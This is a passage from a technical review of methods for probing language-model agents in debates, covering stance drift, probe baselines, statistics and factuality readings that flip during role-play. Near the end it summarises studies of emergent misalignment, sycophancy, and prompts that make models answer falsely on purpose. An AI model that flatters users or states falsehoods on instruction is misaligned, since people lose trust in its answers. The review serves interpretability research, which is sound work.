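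Ko and Geiping also describe the debates as paths through a "latent space". They build this space from text embeddings, although in interpretability research the phrase often refers to a model's activations. A separate, smaller model, SBERT, converts each response into 384 numbers, so that responses with similar content get similar numbers. Across 17 pairings, the two models' final responses were on average 24% closer together in this space than the final responses each model gave when debating itself. This shows that the models wrote more alike, but it is not direct evidence about their internal states. It also does not show that their stances converged, since Grok's responses became similar to its partners' while the stances stayed apart.

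### Drift without a partner

Jang and colleagues tested what makes agents hold a position. They put six agents in a group, three on each side of a question. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds, and after every round the agents privately chose one of the two positions. The researchers ran the experiment with six models.

In one version, nothing in the debate reminded the agents of their starting position, and 40% to 50% of them, depending on the model, ended on the other side. A 50% rate can reflect consensus rather than random switching, since exactly half of a group split three to three must change sides for it to become unanimous. GPT-6-sol's groups became unanimous when asked whether to put the environment or economic growth first, with all six agents choosing the environment.

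Another version added one line to the prompt for the first speech, telling the agent which side it supported. With this line, at most 1% of GPT-6-sol agents changed sides, compared with between 1% and 27% of agents on the other five models. Having agents argue their side in an opening statement worked about as well.

The line can even override a view that the agent has just expressed. In a separate experiment on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, the line contradicted the latest answer of 30% to 49% of the agents who received it. Of those agents, 88% to 100% ended on the side that the line named. (The researchers had modeled these agents on participants in a real citizens' poll, whose opinions the agents did not reproduce.)

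The line appeared only in the first round, so something else must have kept agents to their stance in later rounds. Jang and colleagues traced this to the agent's own earlier speeches. In a version with opening statements, no GPT-6-sol agent left its side. That was still true when the researchers hid one like-minded participant's speeches from the final survey, but when they hid the agent's own speeches, 47% chose the other side. An agent may report a steady stance because it can read what it said before. Jang and colleagues do not claim to know whether this is consistency, self-persuasion or obedience to what looks like an instruction.

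A researcher studying model internals can state the position once in an instruction, let the agent argue it, and remove the instruction before recording later turns. The agent will probably keep its side. A probe then cannot succeed by reading the stance from the instruction, though it could still read it from the agent's speeches.

Much of the movement between sides happens even without a partner. Jang and colleagues repeated the debates as "sealed monologues", in which each agent saw only its own earlier speeches. Between 39% and 44% of agents changed sides, compared with 41% to 50% in the real debates. In five of the six models, the groups ended with almost the same average division as in the debates. The other participants did have some effect. For GPT-6-sol, a group's final count differed between debate and monologue by about a third of an agent more than between two runs of the monologue.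 Most of this extra difference came from the one question on which the model had no strong preference.

A supporter who becomes an opposer during a debate may therefore not have been persuaded. A researcher studying persuasion should also run the same agent alone for the same number of turns, and attribute to the partner only the extra change in position seen in the debate.

### How far one turn moves an opinion

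Brockers and colleagues estimated these influences separately. They ran dialogues between two agents for every combination of five starting opinions, from −2 to +2, and measured both opinions after each round. Their model predicts how far agent i, with opinion xᵢ, moves in the next round when its partner j has opinion xⱼ. Its two most important terms are

shift = α·e^(−t/τ₁)·(xⱼ − xᵢ) + β·e^(−t/τ₂)·(b − xᵢ).

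The first term is the partner's pull, which grows with the distance between the two opinions. The second is the pull of b, the model's default opinion on the topic. The numbers α and β set the strength of each pull, and the exponential factors make both fade as the round number t increases, at rates set by τ₁ and τ₂. Two other terms allow for a tendency to agree with any statement and for an effect of the first speaker's opening position on the second speaker.

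Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.2, β is 0.3 and the model's default is +2. An opposer at −2 debates a supporter at +2. In the first round (t = 0), the partner moves the opposer up by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and the default moves it up by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so it ends at 0, a neutral position. The supporter is already at the default, so only its partner moves it, down by 0.8 to 1.2. The gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 1.2 after one exchange.

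This opposed pair cannot show how much of the opposer's movement was due to its partner, because the partner and the model's default both pull it in the same direction. If the partner also starts at −2, the first term is zero and the opposer still moves up by 1.2. Separating persuasion from the model's default therefore also requires the agreeing pairs of a crossed design.

In the six language models that Brockers and colleagues tested, a model's default opinion usually influenced it more than its partner did. The partner had relatively more influence on GPT-4o-mini and Grok, but these two also changed their opinions least overall. The tendency to agree varied widely, and was strong for Llama and negative for Qwen. Researchers can use these estimates to identify which agents are likely to drift, but not to see what happens inside the model, because the estimates describe only reported opinions.

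### Arguing against the model's own leaning

The default opinion can be a problem even if the agent never reverts to it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, five times each. They took each model's most frequent answer to a question as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. "Belief" here means a stable answer, regardless of what produces it.

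The models then debated each other before a judge model, sometimes arguing for their prior beliefs and sometimes against them. They were more persuasive when arguing for their beliefs. Yet when a different model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, it rated those against the debater's belief higher, particularly for clarity and relevance. These results seem to conflict, and the reason is unclear. A detectable difference between the arguments a model agrees with and those it doesn't is enough for probing.

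As before, let s be the agent's own stance (+1 or −1), and let q be the model's leaning on the topic, coded the same way. Then a = s·q is +1 when the agent argues with the model's leaning and −1 when it argues against it. On a single topic q is fixed, so a always equals s or always equals −s. If the model leans toward free tuition, for example, every supporter argues with its leaning and every opposer argues against it. A probe for "own stance" might therefore detect only whether the agent is arguing with or against the model's leaning, and no number of debates on tuition would reveal this.

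The solution is to choose topics so that the model leans toward supporting half of them and opposing the other half, which makes s and a uncorrelated across the whole set. Wording each statement both ways can help, but a model that tends to agree with any statement may not reverse its answer when the wording is reversed, so the researcher has to measure the leaning for each wording.

Letting agents pick a side is not a reliable way to measure their prior beliefs. Carro and colleagues told each debater about a judge whose views conflicted with its own, then asked the debater to choose a side to defend. The models tended to choose the judge's side.

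Agents can also drift from their assigned position when the model leans strongly the other way. Siahkamari and colleagues assigned some agents to argue that natural processes are the main cause of climate change. Before the debate, these agents averaged 2.59 on a scale from 0 (natural causes) to 6 (human causes), so they barely held their position to begin with. After 20 rounds they averaged 3.89, past the midpoint of 3. By contrast, the one-line reminder used by Jang and colleagues kept most agents in position, but their debates lasted only three rounds and concerned policy choices, not a scientific finding.

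### A check to run before any probing

Before training a probe, the researcher should calculate how often the agents held their assigned stances. Let xₜ be an agent's measured stance after turn t, on the scale from −2 to +2. The agent holds its assigned stance s at that turn if s·xₜ is above a margin fixed in advance, such as 0.5. The hold rate is the share of turns at which the agent holds its stance. A separate measurement before the first turn shows whether the agent had taken up its stance to begin with.

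The researcher should report the hold rate by topic, by turn number and for each combination of the agent's stance and its partner's, because an overall average of 90% could hide a topic on which every opposer gave in immediately. It also helps to have a judge model rate the stance of each message without being told which stance the agent was assigned, since the agent's own report may not match what it wrote.

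Some apparent failures will be measurement noise. When Jang and colleagues asked agents the same question again with no debate in between, 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers changed, and the rate ranged from 5% to 30% across the six models. Repeating each measurement a few times shows how much of the failure rate is noise.

If an agent never takes up its assigned stance, the researcher can reword the instruction or replace the topic. Neither change selects for a particular course of debate, because the partner has not spoken yet, but replacing topics does narrow their range. If the agent gives in later, the researcher can keep only the turns before that point, or keep the whole dialogue and label each turn with both the assigned and the measured stance. Researchers can also use dialogues in which an agent gives in to test whether its internal state changed along with its words.

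Discarding every failed dialogue biases the sample. Suppose a model leans toward free tuition, and a researcher runs 100 debates for each of the four combinations of stances. The researcher keeps all 100 debates between two supporters, but only 40 from each of the two opposed combinations, because the opposer often gives in. Of the debates between two opposers, who face no counterarguments, the researcher keeps 70. The agents agree in 170 of the 250 remaining debates. A probe that detects the agent's own stance and predicts the same stance for its partner would therefore be right 68% of the time, instead of 50% in the balanced set of 400.

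The researcher can restore the balance by keeping 40 debates of each kind, but the surviving debates still differ from the discarded ones. The opposers who held out may have written unusually forceful openings or faced unusually weak supporters, and their debates will more often be on topics where the model has no strong leaning. If the study tests whether a model keeps its own view separate from its partner's, the filter may have removed the cases where it fails to.

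Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who stop taking their treatment, and they often analyze everyone according to the treatment assigned. Researchers studying dialogues can similarly analyze all of them using the assigned stances, then repeat the analysis on only those that passed the check. If a probe separates own stance from partner stance only in the second analysis, the first may have failed because its labels were wrong, or the second may have succeeded because of which dialogues passed. Labeling every turn in the full set with its measured stance helps distinguish these explanations, because it corrects the labels without removing any dialogues.

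## Measuring what the model represents at each turn

Once the dialogues have passed these checks, a researcher can test at every turn whether the studied model's activations reveal its own stance, its partner's, or both. The usual method is to train a separate probe for each stance, following Zhu and colleagues' study of false-belief stories, in which the two views belonged to a character and an all-knowing observer.

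### The template from false-belief stories

Zhu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct each story and statement without any question or instruction. At the last token, they saved the output of every attention head, one of the parallel units that together make up a layer's attention component. For each head they fitted two linear probes of the usual form, one to the labels for the character's view (the protagonist) and one to the labels for the observer's view (the oracle):

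p = σ(w·x + b).

Here x is the head's output. Fitting means choosing w and b to minimize the cross-entropy loss,

L = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

where N is the number of examples and yᵢ is 1 if the label of example i is "true" and 0 if it is "false". The loss is low when the probe gives the correct label a high probability, and confident mistakes raise it most.

Over 100 random splits of the data, the best head for the oracle's view averaged 97.8% accuracy and the best head for the protagonist's averaged 78.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The stories also form a crossed design, in which the two labels agree if Noor sees the swap, as in an agreeing pair, and are opposite if she misses it, as in an opposed pair. A "protagonist" probe that tracked the oracle's view instead would score 100% when the labels agree and 0% when they are opposite. The best protagonist head scored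 80.7% and 76.2% respectively, which rules this out.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a four-way probe, which predicts both labels at once. It has a weight vector for each of the four combinations and turns the four scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(wₖ·x + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

The probe on the best head's output reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. A probe that decoded the oracle's view perfectly but the protagonist's only at chance would reach 50%, so that head's output contained information about both.

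The steering direction that doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs came from the four-way probe. Steering along the direction from the separate protagonist probe barely changed accuracy, from 33% to 30%, while steering against the oracle direction raised it to 49%. A direction that predicts a view well may therefore have little influence on answers. The gain was less convincing in a second model, DeepSeek-7B. Its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories for which it answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly rose only from 37% to 38%, compared with 31% to 58% in Mistral. Steering seems mainly to have made DeepSeek favor the false-belief answer.

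### What later studies confirmed and questioned

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) repeated the probing on the residual streams of 12 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy on the protagonist's view generally rose with model size, to about 80% in Llama-2-13B, although Pythia-12B reached only about 60%. Training a model to follow instructions raised accuracy by up to 29 points. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance.

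Accuracy on the protagonist's view fell when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement or added a statement from another story, while accuracy on the oracle's view stayed at about 95% or above. Even the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, reached 95% on the oracle's view, so high accuracy on that label does not require a capable model. Matching the statement to the latest event in the story may be enough.

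The method has also worked on video. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed models short clips of two agents moving between rooms, where a closed door hides what happens behind it. Probes on many attention heads, from the middle layers onward, recovered what the protagonist would believe. However, the researchers set aside only 148 examples for training and validation, and just 37 of those were for validation. An accuracy of 80% on 37 examples has a standard error of nearly 7 points, and picking the highest score among several hundred heads will overstate how accurate that head is.

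A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), interprets the original result to mean that the model represents the two perspectives separately. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, give a more complicated account. They gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They located a small part of the activations that holds the color Anna believes the cup to be. Swapping this part between contexts changed the model's answer about her belief, and the swap kept 89% to 95% of its effect when the question was about reality instead. This part therefore stores a color without marking whether it belongs to Anna's belief or to reality. A separate part, at the position where the model answers the question, determines whether the model reports the belief or the reality. The pattern held in three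 models with 7 billion parameters.

These sentences are much simpler than a debate, and they contrast a character with reality rather than one speaker with another. But if stances work the same way, a model could store both "support" and "oppose" and connect each to a speaker only when the text requires it. A probe on a token in the middle of a message might then detect a stance but not which speaker holds it.

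Xu's linked models behaved as if this had happened. One copy, the receiver, could read its partner's key-value cache, the vectors that attention stores for text already processed. When the cache occupied the same token positions as the receiver's own text, the receiver named its partner's priority as its own in 49% of answers, even though the cached text identified whose priority it was. It never did so when the partner sent a signed text message instead. Placing the cache before the receiver's text cut the rate to 5% in one model and 43% in the other, but also made the receiver less likely to attribute the priority to its partner. Debating agents exchange text, so they should rarely make such gross errors. But even if a probe recovers a partner's view from a model's activations, the model may not attribute that view to its partner.

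### From stories to debates

To apply the method to debates, the researcher must first choose the token at which to read the activations. The obvious candidate is the last token before the studied agent's reply. The last token of the partner's message comes slightly earlier and is less affected by any instruction about how to reply. The researcher can also append a question, such as "What does the other participant think of free tuition?", and read the activations at its end. The results of Steele and colleagues suggest that the activations there are most likely to link a view to whoever holds it. However, the question may cause the model to compute something it did not represent during the debate.

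Some researchers average over tokens. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) trained probes to detect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One version used a single token, and another used the running average over all tokens since the start of the conversation. The average is less noisy but reacts slowly. If an agent changes sides in its twentieth message, the first nineteen still dominate the average.

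The layer to probe is harder to choose in advance. Zhu and colleagues found the most informative heads in the middle layers, but the best layer for stance may differ by model. The researcher therefore trains a probe at every layer, uses one set of topics to pick the most accurate probe, and reports its accuracy on another set.

The researcher then gives each saved vector two labels, one for the speaker's own stance and one for its partner's. In a tuition debate between opposed agents, the labels at the supporter's turn are "support" and "oppose". The researcher trains one probe for each label and a four-way probe for the combinations support–support, support–oppose, oppose–support and oppose–oppose. Pooling turns gives each probe more training data, but the researcher should still report accuracy separately for each turn, because the partner's stance may be easy to read just after its opening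 statement and hard ten messages later.

The test debates must be on topics that are not in the probe's training data. If the researcher splits turns at random, consecutive messages from one debate can end up in both the training and the test set. Splitting by debate avoids this but still lets the probe use arguments that recur across debates on the same topic, such as the burden on taxpayers. With 40 topics, the researcher can train on 32, test on the other eight, and repeat this five times so that every topic is tested once. Each time, the researcher must choose the layer using only the 32 training topics.

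Finally, the researcher tests the probes on swapped roles by having the model read the same script of an opposed debate twice, once from each side. The own-stance and partner-stance labels both reverse, so both probes should reverse their predictions. A probe that only reacts to the latest argument will make the same prediction both times and be right only once. The researcher can also test the own-stance probe against the partner-stance labels in a balanced crossed design, where it should do no better than chance.

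### Why high accuracy may mean little

The partner's messages usually make its stance obvious, so a classifier that sees only the text can often identify it. If a probe on the model's activations predicts the partner's stance with 90% accuracy and a simple word-count classifier reaches 88%, the probe's result shows little more than that the activations contain information from the messages.

*Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (2020) compared probes with text-only classifiers. It trained classifiers on the activations of dialogue models, on word embeddings (vectors that represent words), and on both combined. If adding activations to the embeddings does not raise accuracy, the activations have contributed nothing that the embeddings lacked.

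A study of debates needs several baselines, since each one rules out a different explanation.

| Baseline for partner stance | What it means if the baseline matches the probe |
|---|---|
| Word counts from the partner's messages | Vocabulary is enough |
| An embedding of the conversation from a separate small model | General meaning is enough, and the studied model adds nothing special |
| The studied model's token vectors before the first layer, averaged | The later layers add nothing |
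| The studied model's activations when it reads the partner's messages without a role or stance | Ordinary reading is enough, and taking part in a debate makes no difference |

For a fair comparison, the text classifiers should be trained on the same topics as the probe. At least one should also see everything the model saw, including the instructions. Otherwise the probe could outperform them simply because the model had been told which side it was on.

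Comparing a probe with these baselines measures how far the model has already processed the text. If a linear probe succeeds where a word-count classifier fails, the model has converted something complicated in the text into a form that is simple to read. This does not mean that the activations contain information missing from the text. The model computes them from the text, so a good enough text classifier could match any probe. The probe's success also does not show that the model uses the information.

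For a sharper comparison, the model can read the same debate twice, once from each side. Every transcript then appears with both labels, so a classifier that sees only the transcript must score exactly 50%. To do better, it also needs the instructions and has to match them to the right speaker.

Another approach is to predict something the partner never says. In *ToMATO* (2025), a test of how well models infer mental states, role-playing agents wrote a private thought before each utterance, which the other agent could not see. In the tuition debate, the opposer might privately concede a point about student debt while still arguing against it. A researcher could then test whether a probe on the supporter's activations predicts the concession. The opposer's tone might reveal the concession, so a text baseline is still necessary. The private thought is also generated text, so it may not match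 the opposer's internal state.

Measurements also need to distinguish stating a view from mentioning it. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions, such as the capital of France, after misleading sentences. They inserted the model's activations into a separate run that turned them into text, then scored the text by how often the true answer appeared minus how often the false one did. In Gemma-3 27B, the median score was 0.45 with no added sentence, 0.34 after a neutral mention such as "New York is a city", and −0.35 after a false assertion such as "The capital of France is New York". In Llama-3 70B, the scores were 0.61, 0.49 and 0.21. The neutral mention lowered the score about a seventh as much as the false assertion did in Gemma, and nearly a third as much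 in Llama.

In a debate, the partner could mention taxpayers and student debt without taking a side, for example by listing the groups that spoke at a hearing. A probe for the partner's stance should then stay near the middle.

The order of messages can create a similar shortcut. Steele and colleagues tested whether models could track which of two events a character had seen. Qwen2.5-3B scored 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 points depending on which event came last. The gap suggests that the model was partly repeating the most recent answer. Reporting a probe's accuracy separately by who spoke last would reveal the same problem in debates.

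### Counting topics instead of turns

A dataset with thousands of turns can be much smaller than it looks. Suppose that a probe is 75% accurate on 40 topics with 50 turns each. If all 2,000 turns were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0097,

or about 1 percentage point. But turns on one topic share arguments, vocabulary and the model's leaning. In the worst case, the probe is either right on every turn of a topic or wrong on every turn, so there are really only 40 observations:

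√(0.75 × 0.25 / 40) ≈ 0.068,

or about 7 points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 73% to 77% in the first case and 62% to 88% in the second. A text-only baseline of 70% would lie clearly below the first interval but well inside the second.

Most datasets fall between these extremes. If the correlation between the probe's successes on two turns of the same topic is ρ, and each topic has m turns, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent turns. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.1, this factor is 5.9 and the standard error is 2.4 points, so the 2,000 turns give about as much precision as 340 independent ones. Doubling the turns per topic would reduce the error only to 2.3 points, while doubling the topics would reduce it to 1.7. Researchers with a fixed budget should generally add topics before lengthening debates.

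The researcher can get a suitable interval without knowing ρ by using a bootstrap that resamples whole topics, with all their turns. The researcher should also compare a probe with its baseline topic by topic, because a hard topic tends to lower both scores. If the probe beats the baseline by 5 points on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 15 points across the 40 topics, the standard error of the average difference is 15/√40, or 2.4 points. The probe's advantage is then about twice its standard error, although the separate intervals for the probe and the baseline might overlap heavily.

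The same calculation shows why researchers must choose the layer on separate topics. A useless probe has an expected accuracy of 50%, and with 40 effective observations its standard error is about 8 points. If a researcher tested 32 useless probes with independent errors, one for each layer, the best would score about 66% on average. Neighboring layers give similar results, so the best score would be less inflated in practice, but it could still be mistaken for a real effect.

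### Predicting one agent's activations from the other's

In *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a different method, which needs no stance labels. They tested whether one agent's activations could predict the other's in the same exchange. The idea came from neuroscience, where researchers have found that people's brain activity synchronizes as they interact. In the simulations, two agents played characters with private goals. For example, one wanted to sell a television for more than $400, and the other wanted to buy it for less than $450.

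The researchers saved each agent's activations at the last token of its prompt, just before it replied. They then fitted a linear map from a layer l of agent A to a layer m of agent B, which replied next. They measured the map's success on held-out conversations by R², the share of the variation in B's activations that it predicts. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. For each of A's layers, they took the best-predicted layer of B, replaced any negative value with 0, and averaged over all L layers of A:

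SyncR²(A→B) = (1/L) Σₗ max(0, maxₘ R²(l→m)).

The final SyncR² is the average of this score and the corresponding one for B predicting A.

Six Llama and Mistral models formed 21 pairs, including each model with itself. Each pair contributed 6,500 samples from conversations of at most eight turns. SyncR² was 0.46 when Mistral-7B-v0.2 talked to itself and 0.75 when Llama-3-8B did. As controls, the researchers either replaced agent A with a passive reader that received the same background and conversation, or paired A's activations with B's from one or more turns later. Both changes lowered the score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that synchrony depends on real engagement and on timing.

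The passive-reader control also changes the prompt, because the reader gets no instructions to reply. The researchers record activations before the agent writes anything, so a reader with an identical prompt would have identical activations. The lower score therefore shows that the instructions affect how well A's activations predict B's, but not that social engagement is the reason.

A simpler explanation is that an agent's activations just before it replies partly anticipate the reply. Agent B reads A's reply before B's activations are recorded, so A's activations can predict B's through the text alone. The passive reader has been given no reason to prepare a reply. Researchers could test this explanation by replacing A's reply with an unrelated scripted one before B reads it. If synchrony mostly disappeared, that would mean it had depended on A's reply. Giving A an instruction of similar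 length to summarize the conversation would help show whether preparing to speak in character matters.

The delayed pairing has a similar weakness. Two agents at neighboring turns have read almost the same conversation. Several turns later, B has read messages written after A's activations were recorded, so prediction should get worse even if neither agent represents the other.

The way the data were split may also raise the scores. Zhang and colleagues kept each conversation in either the training or the test set, and SyncR² barely changed when they also kept each pair of characters in only one set. But the 450 tasks came from 90 scenarios, each used with five pairs of characters. Under a random split, nearly every scenario in the test set would also appear in training with other characters. Testing a stance probe on new debates about topics from its training set would create a similar overlap.

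Pairs with higher synchrony also did better at the social tasks, as scored by another model. The correlation was 0.88 for Mistral pairs, 0.89 for mixed pairs and 0.99 for Llama pairs. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so the researchers controlled for how well each model follows instructions. The correlations then fell to 0.81 for Mistral pairs, 0.71 for mixed pairs and 0.27 for Llama pairs. With only six Llama pairs, built from three models, a correlation of 0.27 is indistinguishable from zero, although Zhang and colleagues describe the remaining relationship as significant.

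SyncR² also does not show what information the two agents' activations share, which could be the subject, the tone or the stage of the conversation. In a crossed set of debates, a researcher could feed the predicted activations for B into a probe for B's own stance. If the probe still worked on unseen topics, the shared information would include stance.

### Separating the speaker's emotion from the listener's

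Zhang and colleagues looked for more specific content in a further experiment with two of the models. Each agent began its turn by naming its emotion, chosen from eight options such as joy, fear and anger, and the program hid this word from its partner. Probes on an agent's activations predicted the partner's previous and next emotions better than a baseline that always gave the average distribution. They predicted the kind of statement the partner would make next, such as a request or a promise, only slightly better than the baseline.

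An angry message usually sounds angry even with the word hidden, so this result also needs a text-only baseline. The two agents' emotions were probably correlated as well (both may be joy in a friendly conversation, for example), so a probe could predict the partner's emotion from the agent's own. Sofroniew and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the two speakers' emotions independently, so the nearly orthogonal directions they found are stronger evidence that a model can represent two speakers' states separately.

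A researcher can make the same comparison for stance by calculating the cosine between the weight vectors of the own-stance and partner-stance probes. A value near −1 would suggest that the model represents both stances on a single axis, with the partner opposite the agent, while separate representations would produce a value near 0. But a value near 0 can easily arise by accident, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, and noise in the probes also pushes the value toward zero. The researcher should therefore train two own-stance probes on different halves of the topics and calculate the cosine between them. If it is 0.9, a cosine near 0 between own and partner stance is evidence of separate representations, but if it is only 0.1, the probes are too noisy to tell.

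## Testing one model that speaks for both sides

In a study published in January 2026, Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured whether a model represents a given answer to a question as factual, and whether that changes when the model switches sides in an argument. This differs from a stance probe, which predicts which side a speaker is on. The team ran most of its analyses on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters.

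### The margin score

The researchers had a language model write sets of yes/no questions. In each set, the factual answer was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half. They appended each question to a conversation and read the residual stream at the answer token, once for each answer. A logistic regression on general-knowledge questions then gave them a "factuality" direction w. The score of an answer is its logit, the number that the function σ would convert to a probability:

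ℓ = w·h + b.

The margin of a set of N questions is the average difference between the score of the factual answer and the score of the other answer:

M = (1/N) Σᵢ [ℓ(factual answer to question i) − ℓ(other answer to question i)].

The margin is positive when the direction ranks factual answers higher and negative when the ranking has flipped. In a balanced set, a direction that detects only the word "Yes" gets a margin of zero, because its gains on half of the questions cancel its losses on the other half.

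This invented example has two questions, each read once in an empty context and once after a debater has argued that it is conscious.

| Question | Context | Factual answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have feelings? (No) | Empty | 2.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Do you lack inner experience? (Yes) | Empty | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Do you have feelings? (No) | After the speech | −2.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
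| Do you lack inner experience? (Yes) | After the speech | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

The margin is (3.5 + 1.5)/2 = 2.5 in the empty context and (−3.0 − 1.0)/2 = −2.0 after the speech. The average of all the scores also falls, from 0.25 to −1.0, but a fall that affected every answer equally would leave the margin unchanged. Lampinen and colleagues saw both effects in one conversation about consciousness, where the scores for all answers drifted toward "non-factual" and the factual and non-factual answers also swapped order.

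### The opposite-day control

Gemma 3 27B answers 99% of the general questions correctly in an empty context. A direction fitted there could track either truth or the answer the model would give, because the two almost always coincide.

To separate them, the researchers wrote a prompt in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted replies place the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica and describe the Earth as larger than the sun. After this prompt, Gemma answers only 11.8% of the general questions correctly. If the empty and opposite-day contexts contribute equally to the fit, a direction that only follows the model's own answers is right about (99.0 + 11.8)/2 = 55% of the time, so it is nearly useless. For this reason, the researchers fitted their main factuality direction on both contexts. They also tried a direction fitted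 only in the empty context and got fairly similar results in the later conversations.

Fitting a separate probe for each context would not show whether the probes track truth or the model's output. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%, yet linear probes could still predict its "True" or "False" output. Long and colleagues conclude that the model's factual signal survives the instruction. But they trained a new probe for each instruction, and when a model nearly always says the opposite of the truth, a probe for its output is also a probe for truth with the sign reversed. Distinguishing the two requires a single direction that has to work in both contexts.

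### An argument about consciousness

For the central test, a large language model wrote a script in which two language models argue over whether they are conscious, one for and one against. The researchers replayed the script and measured the margin on questions about consciousness as the argument went on. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth with the role the model was playing.

This result comes from a single script. The researchers acknowledge that they studied few conversations overall, because each one needs its own set of questions. Even two hundred questions about one argument would test only that argument, because the questions, like many turns on one topic, are not independent.

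A simpler possible explanation for the swing is that the reading follows the most recent argument, regardless of who made it. The latest message argues for the side the model has just voiced, so either role or recent content could produce the swing. A researcher could test this by ending the script with one debater fairly summarizing the other's case. If the margin follows roles, it should stay with the speaker's side, but if it follows recent content, it should move toward the side being summarized.

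### Other conversations, stories and model sizes

The remaining experiments used conversations that move in one direction instead of alternating. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and another is about chakras, the energy centers of some spiritual traditions. The researchers also recorded how accurately Gemma 3 27B answered the questions in each context.

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
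|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not listed |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not listed | not listed | 0% |

Accuracy on general-knowledge questions barely dropped in either conversation, but accuracy on the topic under discussion fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Similarly, the factuality readings flipped for questions related to the conversation but mostly did not for general ones. The accuracy figures do not cover the scripted argument, so it is unclear whether the model's answers there changed with the margin.

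Most of these conversations were replayed scripts, some written by different models, with the participant renamed Gemma. When Gemma generated its own side of a conversation, the readings flipped in a similar way. This suggests that, at least for this measurement, researchers can use replayed scripts for the control they give.

Openly fictional stories changed Gemma's factuality readings much less than the conversations did. The readings barely moved after a science-fiction story, attributed to Gemma, about a civilization inside the sun. They moved somewhat more after a story about a language model called Gemma that gains consciousness. The content of a text therefore cannot explain the whole change. The comparison is loose, though, because a story narrates events rather than asserting and defending claims as a debater does.

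The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker flips, and the 4B version showed little reliable change. The researchers could not tell whether scale itself was responsible or the smallest model processes long contexts less well. A study of opposed agents that used only a very small model might miss the effect. Qwen3 14B also flipped on opposite day, but the researchers could not test it on consciousness because it answered only 52.2% of those questions correctly even in an empty context.

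The flips also appear with contrast-consistent search, which uses no labeled answers and looks for a direction that gives opposite readings to "yes" and "no". The researchers ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of held-out general questions correctly. After long conversations, these directions often did worse than chance on questions about the conversation's topic, and sometimes on general questions too.

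In a steering experiment, the researchers read activations at the token before the answer and found a direction that predicts a "yes". Adding this direction in an empty context made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to the chakra questions, but adding it after the chakras conversation made "no" more likely. On the consciousness questions, it had a similar effect in both contexts. A steering vector that works in a short test can therefore have the opposite effect after a long conversation, and one that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

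### Role-play or a change of belief

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the swing as role-play, in which the model rearranges its representations to suit the character it is voicing without changing its mind in any deeper sense. (Shanahan, who set out the role-play account of language models, is a co-author of the study.) The rapid alternation, the weak effect of stories, and the similar results for replayed and on-policy conversations all support this interpretation.

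Another interpretation is that the model really does change what it treats as true. The speed of the swing counts against this but does not refute it, since a belief could in principle last only as long as the context that supports it. One of the researchers' results also does not fit pure role-play neatly. When they added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the user says that the model is being evaluated and the model criticizes its earlier answers, the margin on chakras moved back toward the factual side but did not fully recover. If the model had simply dropped a character, perhaps no trace of it should remain, although the earlier conversation was still in the context and may have continued to cue the character.

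Sturgeon and colleagues compared role-play with a deeper change, emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad data, such as harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in general. They put truth readings on a scale from 0 (the average false statement) to 1 (the average true one). In Llama 3.3 70B, emergent misalignment raised the readings of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. Training the model to speak as a historical figure raised the readings of the figure's outdated beliefs by only 0.05. When told that many experts disagree, the misaligned model stood by its false claims 56% of the time, compared with 14% for the model trained to play the figure. It also reasoned consistently from those claims 82% of the time, compared with 35%.

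A researcher can run the same tests on a debater without first defining belief. After the model argues for the pro side, the researcher could challenge its claim, then ask a question whose answer depends on that claim. If the model immediately abandons the claim and reasons as though it had never made it, role-play describes the behavior better than belief does.

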